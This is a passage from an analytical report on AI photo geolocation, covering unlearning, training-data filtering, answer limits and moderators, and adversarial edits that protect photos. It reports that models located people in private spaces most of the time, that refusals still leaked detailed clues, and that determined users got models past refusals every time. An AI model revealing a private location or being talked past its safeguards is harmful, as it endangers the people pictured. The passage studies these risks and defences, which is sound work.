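A model can be wrong quite often and still save an analyst time, provided that its suggestions are specific enough to check quickly. As an invented example, suppose that finding a location from scratch takes three hours, checking a suggestion takes 20 minutes, and one suggestion in four is right. Checking suggestions until one is right then takes 80 minutes on average, instead of 180. But if the model supplies only the right neighbourhood, so that each check takes an hour, the average rises to 240 minutes,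 and the analyst would do better to start from scratch.

Checking a suggested location may also take less skill than finding it. Someone who couldn't identify a town from its roofs can still compare the photo with Street View or go there. A suggestion that needs a human check therefore doesn't always need an expert, and the protection that Anthropic describes came from the scarcity of experts.

The amount of checking needed also depends on the user. Bellingcat needs exact locations to keep its reputation, and Postma and Ramalho warn that military mistakes can kill people. A stalker who already knows the person may need only the name of the holiday resort. A surveillance office that produces thousands of reports a month may accept many errors, because most of the harm falls on the people it wrongly identifies. Such users can still act on an inaccurate model's answers.

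## Removing the ability from a model

A developer can stop a model from answering questions about location without changing what the model knows. But anyone who runs an open-weight model can undo such restrictions, so keeping the ability out of the weights would be a more lasting measure. Developers could try to prevent the ability from forming by filtering the training data, or try to remove it afterwards by unlearning, which changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest.

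A short search of the literature found no experiment that removes geolocation itself. Researchers have removed other knowledge from models, including knowledge of dangerous biology, celebrities' names, invented people's private details and objects such as apples. These results apply to geolocation only so far as working out where a photo was taken resembles knowing who is in it.

### Three tests of success

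*On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) sets three goals for unlearning. The model should no longer be able to recover or infer the chosen information, but it should keep the knowledge the developer wants to retain and its general ability with images and language.

To pass the first test for geolocation, a model would need to show a much larger median error on new photos, however the user phrases the question. A model that declines to name a city but picks the right one from a list of five fails this test. The second test covers related knowledge, such as what the Eiffel Tower is called or which languages people speak in Peru. The third covers uses of image models, including reading signs and describing streets to blind users.

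Jia, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*, define forgetting more strictly, requiring the changed model to respond like one retrained from scratch without the data in question. A developer could leave out a celebrity's photos and biography, but it is much harder to say which data a model would have to lack never to have learned geolocation.

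### The usual objective

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Words Before Pixels*, write the usual training objective as a sum of two terms:

L(θ) = L_forget(θ; D_f) + β × L_retain(θ; D_r)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. The forget set D_f contains examples of what the developer wants to remove, and the retain set D_r contains examples of what the model should keep. The number β determines how heavily damage to the retain set counts against progress on the forget set. In the simplest version, with x for a photo, q for a question and y for the answer, the two terms are

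L_forget = average of ln p(y | x, q) over D_f

L_retain = −average of ln p(y | x, q) over D_r

Training lowers the sum of a forget term and a retain term, which makes the answers in the forget set less probable and keeps those in the retain set probable. The forget term is the ordinary training loss with its sign reversed. This method is called gradient ascent.

The reversed loss has no minimum, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the total by making an already improbable answer even less probable, regardless of what else this damages. *Rethinking Post-Unlearning Behavior of Large Vision-Language Models* (Kim, Yang and Jung, 2025) reports that after gradient ascent, a model given a photo of the singer Rihanna wrote the word "known" over and over. Yao and colleagues use a variant called negative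 preference optimisation, which makes smaller updates once the unwanted answer has become unlikely. In Kim and colleagues' test, that variant produced an empty answer.

### Choosing what to forget

A forget set for a celebrity can consist of photos of that person and facts about them. No such set covers geolocation, because the user supplies a new photo and the model infers the place from whatever the photo shows.

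A developer could fill the forget set with varied photos, the question "Where was this taken?" and the correct answers, and put the same photos in the retain set with other questions. *SIEVE* (Goh, Cap and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement for facts about people. The goal is for a model to forget someone's date of birth but still answer a question about their hobby from the same picture. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (Bhaila, Komanduri and colleagues, 2025) similarly splits questions about 400 synthetic faces, with the aim that models forget some people's health and criminal records but keep the rest of their profiles.

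The location of a street, unlike a person's date of birth, can often be worked out from the answers to other questions about it. A model can still infer the location if it recognises clues, such as the words on a sign or the shape of a roof, and knows where they occur. A user could ask it what the sign says and then ask where people speak that language. Weakening the model's recognition of clues would make it worse at describing pictures, and weakening its knowledge of where they occur would make it worse at answering geography questions.

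Unlearning could still help if, as James Hays suspects, models usually go straight from the picture to the name of the place. Working out the location through separate questions takes more effort and probably loses visual information that the model can use but can't describe.

Recognizing landmarks is the part of geolocation most like recalling a list of facts, so it suits the usual objective best. But identifying a landmark such as the Taj Mahal does little harm. People hiding from someone are in more danger when a model guesses the location of an ordinary back street, and that guess depends on inference.

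It is also unclear how a model should respond after the ability has been removed. Kim and colleagues found that models treated with existing methods produced gibberish, refused, or named the wrong person. They trained their own model to describe visible features instead, such as hair and clothing. This works for faces because a description of someone's hair rarely identifies them. It would work badly for a street, because describing the shop signs, roofs and number plates would give the user much of the evidence needed to find it.

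### Filtering the training data

The closest test of preventing a model from learning an ability used language models. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch for *Deep Ignorance*, with and without documents related to biological weapons. They used another language model to extract key terms from 24,453 specialist documents, then searched the training data for those terms. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. A milder version sent the documents flagged in the final stage to a classifier and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering increased the total computation by less than 1%.

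The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when they had to rate each possible answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. They also tried to improve on filtering by training models on documents with false biology, but this brought no clear benefit. It often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions, perhaps because the models still learned the vocabulary from the documents. A developer who taught a model wrong locations would probably have similar problems.

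Geographic knowledge is much more widely spread than the material O'Brien and colleagues removed. Basu and colleagues' counts imply that 42% to 45% of captions for common subjects name a location, about five times the share of documents that O'Brien and colleagues filtered out. A developer who dropped all those images would lose a large part of the training set. The developer could keep the images by replacing only the place names, changing "a street market in Hanoi" to "a street market in a city". But a filter would have to distinguish Turkey the country from the bird and Jordan the country from Michael Jordan, and the language of a caption would still hint at the country.

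O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. They contrast this with general tendencies, such as writing toxic text, which filtering has not reliably prevented. This distinction suggests that filtering could remove the name of a particular village more easily than the general look of southern Europe. Models trained on images without captions still learn some geography, and *No Filter* showed that restricting captions to English weakens geolocation without eliminating it.

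O'Brien and colleagues' filtered biology models showed another weakness of filtering, one that matters more for photos. The models could still make good use of a passage that contained the answer. A geolocation question always comes with similar help, because the photo supplies the clues. If the model can also search the web, it can look up a shop name it never saw in training. Filtering should therefore reduce a model's ability to recognise places from memory much more than its ability to work out a location from a legible sign.

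### Changing different parts of a trained model

Researchers disagree about which part of a vision-language model to change to make it unlearn an ability. Jia and colleagues argue that changing the language decoder, which writes the answer, mostly teaches the model to avoid certain words. They prefer to change the vision encoder, so that the model can no longer tell the relevant images apart.

The HFRU method has two stages. The first trains the encoder on pictures from the forget set with deliberately wrong captions, such as "rabbit" for "dog". In the second, the model writes five answers to each question, and an automatic score penalises the forgotten word and its synonyms and rewards a correct but more general word, such as "animal". The decoder stays unchanged in both stages.

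Jia and colleagues tested HFRU and eight other methods on Qwen2.5-VL with 3 billion parameters, using photos of ten celebrities. They asked the model open questions about the person's name and yes/no questions about whether the photo showed a particular person. In the table, "forgotten" is the share of answers about the forgotten people that failed to identify them, and "kept" is the share of answers about the other people that succeeded. The last column is the average score on four general benchmarks.

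| Method | Forgotten, open | Kept, open | Forgotten, yes/no | Kept, yes/no | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.3% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 59.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 100.0% | 0.0% | 5.3% | 97.3% | 59.9 |
| SLUG (selected layers) | 95.7% | 22.3% | 12.3% | 94.9% | 26.3 |
| SAUCE (internal activity) | 93.7% | 70.6% | 92.0% | 70.6% | 49.7 |
| HFRU (vision encoder) | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 60.5 |

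After gradient ascent, the model never named the people it was trained to forget, but it still recognised them in about 95% of the yes/no questions. It also stopped naming the people it was supposed to remember, while its general benchmark score did not change. A developer who checked only open questions about the forgotten people and general benchmarks would have considered this a success. Similarly, a model could lose its knowledge of landmarks, or still recognise cities it no longer names, without its general score changing.

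HFRU did well on every measure. On a second dataset, which contained objects, it forgot the target in 99.3% of answers and kept 99.5% of the others. It did nearly as well on sketches, a style it had not trained on. The general benchmarks include OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, the skill most at risk when geolocation is removed. But the published figure averages four tests, so it could hide a loss in reading.

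No method in the table changes only the decoder, so the table does not cleanly compare the encoder with the decoder. A version of HFRU that trained the whole model provides better evidence. It forgot much less on yes/no questions than the version that trained only the encoder, apparently because the decoder had learned to avoid words. But changing only the encoder does not ensure forgetting. Lin and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, later tested another encoder-only method, RAZOR, which forgot only 7% on yes/no questions. Their results for gradient ascent also differ from the earlier ones, with 100% forgotten on yes/no questions and a general score of 46.6, so the figures for weaker methods evidently depend a good deal on the training settings.

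HFRU's reward for general words could be adapted to geolocation by teaching a model to say "a European city" instead of "Ghent". Changing the encoder would be harder. It can unlearn a face by discarding small differences between faces, but to unlearn which country a street is in, it would have to discard differences between roofs, plants and scripts, which the model also needs to describe the street. Some location information might also survive in the encoder's earlier layers, since retraining only the last block of CLIP's encoder nearly doubled its accuracy on Los Angeles districts.

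### Attention values and text-only examples

SIEVE targets a different part of the model, the attention values. In an attention layer, each position in the input gathers information from the others. Attention weights determine how much each position contributes, and attention values are the content it contributes. On the forget set, Goh and colleagues train the model to shrink these values towards zero and make the original answer less likely. On the retain set, they train it to keep the values close to those of a frozen copy of the original model and to keep answering correctly.

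The researchers tested SIEVE on a benchmark with 500 invented people and 153 real celebrities, after teaching the models the profiles. On multiple-choice questions with a photo, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 20.1% on facts it was meant to forget, from 43.8% to 39.2% on facts it was meant to retain, and from 46.2% to 43.9% on facts about celebrities. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on facts it was meant to forget fell from 52.8% to 27.7%, but its score on fill-in-the-blank questions about facts it was meant to retain also fell, from 30.7% to 16.3%. The side effects therefore depended on both the model and the type of question.

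When Goh and colleagues left out the term that ties the values to the original model, LLaVA forgot a little more, but its accuracy fell to 18.5% on retained facts and 10.1% on celebrities. The forgotten and retained knowledge overlapped so much in the model that suppressing the former damaged the retained knowledge unless the training specifically protected it. A developer can protect only what the retain set covers, so for geolocation the set would have to cover every use of signs, buildings and landscapes that the developer wants to keep.

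Yao and colleagues tested whether unlearning requires images. They took unsafe requests that came with images and replaced some of the images with written descriptions. After training on 1,000 text-only examples, LLaVA refused or deflected 58.8% of unsafe test requests, compared with 35.3% after training on 1,000 examples with images. A mixture of 1,000 text-only examples and 500 with images reached 97.5%, perhaps partly because it contained more examples. Their method, ModRoute, measures how strongly each example would alter the model through its image and converts the examples with the strongest effect to text. With half the examples converted, the model refused or deflected 97.6% of unsafe requests, but also 30.5% of safe ones, up from 10.6% before unlearning.

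Text-only examples suit this task because the unwanted behaviour is a kind of writing. Yao and colleagues leave more visual targets, such as identities and object categories, for future work. For geolocation, a text-only example might describe a sign reading "KELUAR" and train the model not to answer "Indonesia or Malaysia". This would weaken the model's general knowledge of languages but have little effect on what it recognises directly from a picture.

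Bhaila and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and add two small networks. One detects whether a photo belongs to someone who asked for removal, and the other rewrites the parts of the image representation that are least relevant to the question. This suits a company with a known list of people. It would not help with geolocation, where any photo could be sensitive. Anyone with the weights could also leave out the added networks.

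### Erasing a direction

Linear concept erasure is the most direct method mathematically. A probe may find that one direction in a model's internal activity shows whether a photo comes from Peru. Call that direction u, a list of numbers scaled to length 1, and call the model's internal list for a photo z. The dot product u · z measures how much "Peru" the list contains, and erasure subtracts it:

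z′ = z − (u · z) u

After the subtraction, u · z′ is zero for every photo, so a probe that reads along u detects nothing. But the subtraction also removes part of any concept whose direction is not at right angles to u. If the direction for Spanish text has a cosine of c with u, erasing u removes c² of that direction's squared length, which is 1% when c is 0.1 and 49% when c is 0.7.

Removing one direction may still leave others from which a probe can predict the country. To stop every linear probe, erasure has to make the model's average internal representation of a photo the same for all countries. With K countries, this can require removing up to K − 1 directions, or 210 for the 211 countries and territories in Country211. CLIP's ViT-L/14 describes each photo with 768 numbers, so the erasure could remove more than a quarter of the dimensions. A map as fine as PlaNet's, with 26,263 cells,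 could in principle require removing all of them. The number needed in practice is probably much lower, because neighbouring places look alike, but it should rise as the locations become more precise.

Even complete linear erasure can leave information that a neural network could use. Suppose that photos from one country show either both of two features or neither, and photos from another always show exactly one. The average for each feature can be the same in both countries, but a network that considers the features together can still tell the countries apart.

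Experiments on removing concepts show related limits. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes a test that replaced parts of images associated with a concept, such as the sea around a ship. The model still classified 96% of the altered images correctly, and its internal activity still contained the missing concepts, apparently inferred from the rest of the scene. Erasing a concept directly from the internal activity reduced its measured strength to zero, but the subtraction guarantees that result. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) applies a similar technique to image generators and reports small but consistent changes to other concepts. One reason is that the text encoder mixes information from neighbouring words, so the representation of "church" also contains information about the rest of the sentence.

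### Whether location can be separated from sight

The main evidence that one ability can be removed separately is that targeted methods have done little damage to a model's other abilities. HFRU removed faces and objects with almost no measured damage elsewhere. *CLIPErase* (2024) reports results for an image generator that used CLIP's text encoder. After unlearning in the encoder, the share of pictures with recognisable apples, among those that should have contained them, fell from 100% to 2%, while the generator could still draw other fruit. For bicycles, the rate fell from 90% to 8%.

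*Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest result for geolocation. The method adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, so that it names a private home's location less precisely than a landmark's. This changes how much the model reveals but leaves the ability in the weights. Across four models and three benchmarks, including one on reading text in pictures, scores fell by less than three percentage points in 11 of 12 cases and by 4.3 points in the other. The benchmarks had only about 200 questions each, too few to measure a small loss reliably.

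*GeoShield* (2025), which presents a way to alter photos before people post them, assumes that an image's representation can be separated into a geographic part and a non-geographic part. This assumption is convenient for designing a method, but the method's success would not prove it.

One argument that geolocation is entangled with a model's other abilities is that they rely on the same clues. *GeoCloak* (2026) describes models as combining visual, textual, architectural and environmental evidence, and none of these is exclusively about location. A model that reads "Rua Augusta" on a wall has described part of the picture and also made it much easier to locate. By contrast, a model can lose the ability to recognise apples or celebrities and still describe everything else in the scene.

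Separability and entanglement may each be right about different kinds of photo. Unlearning could plausibly weaken the direct link between the general look of a place and its name with only a modest loss of other abilities, especially for whole countries. It should have much less effect on photos with legible text, as long as the model can read and knows some geography. Most of the social-media-style photos in Grainge, Waheed and colleagues' comparison contained text, so the remaining ability would matter for the pictures people share.

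Unlearning can also fail without anyone noticing, because benchmarks usually check only a model's answers, which cannot show whether the knowledge has left the weights. *LACUNA* (2026) addresses this problem with a test for language models. In that test, even simple unlearning worked well when the researchers knew exactly which weights held the knowledge. Nobody has found such weights for geolocation, and evidence from inside the models suggests that much of the ability is spread out.

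Suppressed knowledge can return after further training. Lin and colleagues conclude that many current methods for removing knowledge from vision-language models hide it more than they remove it. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with earlier safeguards. This suggests that it is better to keep a model from learning something than to suppress it later, at least for knowledge that a filter can find. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can retrain. The developer of a closed model controls its training, but an ordinary update could accidentally restore the ability, so the developer would need to repeat the geolocation test after each update.

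### The missing experiment

A direct test would train three models with the same images, design and amount of training, varying only the captions. The first model would get the original captions, and the second would get captions with every place name replaced by a general word such as "city" or "country". The third model's captions would keep their place names but lose an equal number of other proper nouns, such as brands and people's names, to show how much damage comes simply from less specific captions. Training each version three times, as Pouget and colleagues did, would show how much the results vary by chance.

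The models would have to be large enough to geolocate. CLIP models trained on 15 million image-caption pairs had little zero-shot ability to remove, so the experiment would probably need hundreds of millions of pairs. The researchers could then connect each image encoder to the same language model, as in LLaVA, to test the models as chatbots. The language model would still know geography from text, so this test would show how much of the ability survives when only the captions change.

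The geolocation test should use unpublished photos and report the median error and the share of guesses within 1 km, separately for photos with and without legible text. It should include open questions, yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice between places, because gradient ascent succeeded on one kind of question and failed on another. Probes could check whether location information remains in the model's internal activity when its answers no longer reveal it.

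Separate tests would cover reading text, recognising landmarks and answering general questions about pictures, because averaging the scores would hide the losses that matter most. The landmark test should distinguish a model that cannot name a building from one that can name it but not locate it. Each test also needs enough questions, since the margin of error for a model that is right 60% of the time is about 6.6 percentage points with 210 questions and 1.4 points with 5,000.

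If location is separable, the model without place names should be much worse at geolocation on both kinds of photo, but about as good as the third model at reading and description. If it is entangled, geolocation should still work on photos that contain text, or the other skills should decline along with it. The results could also differ by geographic scale. A model might lose the ability to tell Peru from Bolivia by their landscapes but still find a particular restaurant from its sign.

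In the last stage, the researchers would apply an unlearning method to a copy of the first model. They would then give that copy and the model without place names the same small amount of ordinary geolocation training. If the unlearned copy improved much faster, it had probably kept the knowledge in suppressed form. If both improved quickly, general vision and a little practice would be enough for geolocation, and removing place names would only delay it.

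## Restricting answers and protecting photos

Developers can limit the location information in a model's answers without removing its ability to geolocate photos. People can also alter their photos before posting them so that a model guesses the wrong location.

### Limits on answers

Developers have three main ways to limit answers. In refusal training, a model learns from examples of requests it should decline, and then declines similar ones. A classifier is a separate program that checks the request, the draft answer or both, and blocks the exchange if it looks too likely to break a rule. A precision limit allows a partial answer, such as the country but not the street.

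Refusals and classifiers rely on a guess about why someone is asking, because the request seldom reveals it. Suppose one location request in 1,000 is malicious, and a classifier blocks 90% of malicious requests and 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 900 malicious and 49,950 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises with any rare kind of misuse. Limiting the precision of answers affects harmless users less, because a tourist who learns only the city still has a useful answer.

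### GPTGeoChat

Mendes and colleagues built GPTGeoChat in 2024 to test limits on how precisely a model may reveal a location, because they knew of no public dataset for this. They also measured how well GPT-4V could locate the original Im2GPS test photos when prompted to work from broad areas to narrow ones. It placed 24% within 1 km, with a median error of 13 km, which is far more precise than OpenAI's 2023 system card had suggested.

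For GPTGeoChat, paid annotators bought 1,000 stock photos that looked like social media posts, about half of them from outside the United States. They preferred everyday scenes with readable text to famous landmarks. An annotator who had not seen the correct location then questioned GPT-4V about each photo. After each of the model's 4,072 replies, the annotator recorded how much the conversation had revealed: the country, city, neighbourhood, exact name of the place or coordinates.

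In one conversation, GPT-4V initially identifies the country as the United States because the signs are in English and the prices are in dollars. When the annotator asks about a food truck's menu, the model identifies the phone number's area code as New Orleans. A moderator meant to keep the city private should allow the first reply and block the second.

The moderator in these tests is another model. It receives the photo, the conversation so far and the level of location detail to protect, and determines whether the latest reply reveals anything new at that level or a finer one. Some moderators worked only from written instructions. Others were versions of LLaVA fine-tuned on 400 of the human conversations, or on 400 or 1,000 conversations in which GPT-4V wrote both sides. The test used 500 human conversations.

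The researchers scored single replies by F1, here on a scale from 0 to 1. If P is the share of flagged replies that did reveal too much, and R is the share of revealing replies that the moderator flagged, then

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The fine-tuned models and GPT-4V with instructions all scored about 0.8 at protecting the country, city or neighbourhood. For the exact name of a place, such as a restaurant, the fine-tuned models did 10% to 15% better than GPT-4V. Most of the open models given only instructions did little better than random guessing. For coordinates, a simple text search for new pairs of numbers scored 0.78, and GPT-4V scored 0.76.

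Even a score of 0.8 can allow many leaks over a conversation. A moderator that catches 80% of revealing replies will miss at least one in 49% of conversations that contain three (1 − 0.8³), assuming its errors are independent. Mendes and colleagues therefore deleted the flagged replies and checked what remained. The fine-tuned moderators seldom leaked protected details or withheld permitted ones. Given only instructions, GPT-4V tended to withhold too much and LLaVA to reveal too much.

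A user can also combine the permitted replies with other tools. To test this, Mendes and colleagues gave the location details from those replies to a service that converts place descriptions into coordinates. When GPT-4V was used to keep the city private, the service still placed 3% of photos within 20 km of where they were taken. They thought this might be too many for a social media platform facing automated attacks, since 3% of a million photos is 30,000.

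The fine-tuned approach needed a separate model for each of the five levels. In pilot experiments, a single model given the level as an instruction did poorly, probably because it had too few training examples.

GPTGeoChat starts from a chosen level of location detail to protect. Mendes and colleagues suggest that the photo's owner should choose this level, since a travel influencer may welcome precise answers that would alarm someone posting from home. But a chatbot usually receives a photo without information about who owns it or what the owner wants.

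### Judging sensitivity from the picture

A model could instead judge from the picture how much to reveal. Yang and colleagues tested this and found that models often reveal too much in sensitive contexts. They argue against blanket restrictions because these also block legitimate uses.

Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark, in which people had judged how much an answer should reveal about each photo's location: less than the country, the country or city, or the exact place. The table shows how often two open models revealed too much or too little. "Steering" is the researchers' own method.

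| Method | Qwen3.5, too much | Qwen3.5, too little | Llama 3.2, too much | Llama 3.2, too little |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 43.6% | 9.1% | 40.7% | 20.6% |
| Written privacy policy | 41.7% | 9.5% | 23.9% | 40.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 13.2% | 22.6% | 12.3% | 27.2% |
| Steering | 30.7% | 10.8% | 28.0% | 17.7% |

The written policy barely affected Qwen, and it roughly doubled how often Llama withheld too much. Fine-tuning worked best overall on these two models, but it still produced the wrong level for more than a third of photos.

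Steering relies on a finding about the models' internal activity. Just before four models began to answer, a probe could predict the right level for 54% to 59% of photos, while the answers themselves matched it for only 28% to 47%. The models apparently had more information about how sensitive a picture was than their answers reflected. When this signal calls for less detail, the method changes the internal activity h as the model writes each word:

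h′ = h + αv

Here v is the average difference between very cautious and moderately specific answers, and α sets the strength. A similar vector makes answers more specific when the picture shows a public landmark.

### Whether current models refuse

In tests from 2025 and 2026, refusal rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often declined to give coordinates in the 25-model comparison. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 answered only 29% of direct requests for coordinates. But on a set of photos showing people in private spaces, which any privacy rule should cover, GPT-4.1 gave a location for 90%, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL Plus for 98% and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 100%.

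Refusing does not stop a model from working on the answer. More than 94% of the refusals by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described the location clues in detail and left out only the final answer. Researchers also found that determined users could get both models to answer every time.

Postma and Ramalho report five refusals in Bellingcat's October 2026 test, none of which mentioned privacy. GeoSeer rejected four photos as unsuitable for geolocation, and Mistral's model rejected one as containing too little information. Postma and Ramalho mention no refusals by models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If a model refused none of the 52 photos, its true refusal rate on similar pictures is probably below 6%. But Bellingcat was testing accuracy and did not select photos for their sensitivity, so the models might refuse more often when asked about someone's home.

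General-purpose safety systems may also miss location requests. In *GeoSAFE*, Sanda, Shinde and colleagues report that some models classified more than 40% of unsafe cases as safe. That figure covers several geographic risks, including re-identifying people, so the rate for photo geolocation alone could be higher or lower.

Anthropic announced new classifiers in September 2026, along with its test on 6,000 photos. In the opening summary, it seems to say that they block misuse for both surveillance and conventional weapons development, but its fuller description mentions only requests related to weapons development. Anthropic does not say that the classifiers block requests to work out where a photo was taken. It expects them to be imperfect even for weapons, because the same engineering skills have harmless uses.

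### Asking the model not to answer

Photo owners can add a visible watermark saying that geolocation is not allowed. *GEO-Detective* tested this, and both ordinary chatbots and the paper's own geolocation agent declined to guess the location. The watermark worked best of the four defences tested, and it is much simpler than altering the photo to mislead a model. But it works only if the model follows the notice and nobody crops it out, and it spoils the picture a little.

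### Misleading the model

An adversarial perturbation changes a photo's pixels slightly so that a model misreads it. If x is the photo, δ the set of changes and g the part of a model's output that carries location, software can look for the δ that makes

‖g(x + δ) − g(x)‖

as large as possible, while keeping every change below a limit ε. It calculates which small change to each pixel would affect g most, makes those changes, and repeats. A higher ε gives the software more room to mislead the model but makes the changes easier to see.

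Outsiders cannot make these calculations for a closed model such as GPT-5, so they use public models as stand-ins. *GeoShield* describes a method that tries to isolate the geographic part of CLIP's output. The method uses several public encoders because a change to a photo that misleads all of them is more likely to mislead a model outside that set too.

Wang and colleagues use Stable Diffusion, an image generator that works on a compressed version of a picture and creates images by removing noise step by step. Their method applies this process to an existing photo and adjusts the compressed version z at each step:

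z′ = z − αv

The adjustment v is meant to make GeoCLIP match the picture to a false location while keeping the image smooth and preserving its edges. The generator still produces natural-looking images, so the changes tend to be less visible than changes made directly to pixels.

The researchers tested the method on five commercial models that they had not used to design it. The table shows the share of photos of people in private spaces that each model located to within 1 km and 25 km, without protection and with each of two kinds of protection.

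| Model | 1 km, original | 1 km, GeoShield | 1 km, diffusion | 25 km, original | 25 km, GeoShield | 25 km, diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% | 2.3% | 59.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.8% | 10.8% | 4.3% | 50.6% | 44.1% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% | 2.3% | 56.8% | 50.9% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 14.9% | 3.0% | 61.1% | 56.1% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Plus | 6.9% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 29.8% | 22.0% | 18.2% |

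The diffusion method carried over well at 1 km, but four of the five models still placed between 33% and 46% of the photos within 25 km. It hardly affected accuracy at 750 km. The photos all come from California, so a model that recognises the state will usually be within that distance. Wang and colleagues also tried to hide the country by replacing houses, trees and plants with generated ones, but the models still identified the right country for 50% to 85% of the photos.

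Protection against guesses within 1 km is useful to someone who wants to hide an address, but less useful to someone who posts often. If GPT-5 has a 2.3% chance of placing each protected photo within 1 km, and the results are independent, it has a 21% chance of placing at least one of ten photos that closely, slightly higher than its chance with a single unprotected photo.

### Editing the clues

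*GeoCloak*, published in October 2026, describes a system that edits the clues to a photo's location. It is based on the premise that the most revealing clue is often a minor detail, such as a small floor sign in Khmer that places a scene in Cambodia. A vision-language model lists the clues and ranks them by how precisely they locate the photo. A second component edits them and, if necessary, adds a perturbation. The system undoes any edit that changes the main objects or alters the picture too much, and normally stops when its own model can no longer identify the location.

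Across several models and methods of attack, these edits reduced accuracy at naming the city from 41.2% to 9.9%. GeoShield reduced it to 19.7%, and M-Attack, a perturbation method not designed for geolocation, reduced it to 24.5%. The system uses Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its edits also worked against the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose accuracy fell from 51.3% to 13.8%. The test left out photos dominated by famous landmarks, on the reasonable assumption that people who post them usually don't mind revealing the place.

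The ranking of the older methods depends on the test. In Wang and colleagues' results for private spaces, M-Attack protected photos better than GeoShield at 1 km for all five models. Developers of competing methods ran both comparisons, so an independent test would be more convincing.

### What happens to the picture

Older perturbations can be easy to see. *GeoCloak* reports a study in which people rated the quality of its edited photos at 4.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.63 for M-Attack and 2.53 for GeoShield. The diffusion method scored above 4.85 for both naturalness and similarity to the original, but only three people rated it, and they saw different photos.

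Software must also be able to use a protected photo. Wang and colleagues chose to check captioning, object recognition and the detection of unsafe content. Detecting unsafe content matters because a platform could not safely adopt a method that also hid violent images from its filters.

*GeoCloak* reports the average similarity between CLIP's outputs for the original and protected photos, where 1 means no change. It was 0.92 for the edited photos, 0.77 for M-Attack and 0.42 for GeoShield. GeoShield's figure is low partly because the method is designed to alter CLIP's output, so it may disrupt other software less.

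Editing a sign causes problems that these scores barely measure. A blind person who asks a chatbot to read the sign will get the wrong words, and an investigator may mistake an altered street scene for an accurate record.

### How long the protection lasts

Social media platforms usually resize and compress photos. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of this on a small set and concluded that it slightly strengthened their protection, because the average error grew. But the share of protected photos located within 1 km rose from 0% to 3.3% for GPT-5 and from 0% to 10% for Claude Opus 4.5, which means less protection for someone hiding an address.

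Software designed to remove perturbations weakened the protection further. After such cleaning, Claude placed 13.3% of the protected photos within 1 km, compared with 20% of unprotected photos put through the same process. Changes that misled older models may also fail against newer ones, and an owner cannot update copies that other people have already saved.

### Who bears the cost

Refusals and precision limits can protect people without any action on their part, even in photos that are already online. But they also hinder legitimate users, such as an investigator checking a video or someone trying to identify a street in a family photo. They protect only against people who use a model with such limits, so they don't stop someone who runs an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which was nearly as good as Opus 5 at placing photos within 1 km.

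Photo protection does not require the model developer's cooperation and lets each owner decide what to hide, but it takes time. The diffusion method needs about two minutes per photo on a powerful graphics card, compared with 38 seconds for GeoShield. GeoCloak needs a median of 8.3 minutes and $0.32 per photo, so protecting 1,000 photos one after another would take almost six days and cost about $320. GeoCloak also needs the photo's true location, which the owner has to give to an AI company unless the owner or a trusted organisation runs the whole system on its own computers.

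Platforms could protect photos automatically when people upload them. That would not help with pictures already online, including those that friends, employers or local newspapers have posted. A stranger could still download years of someone's unprotected photos and submit them to any model.
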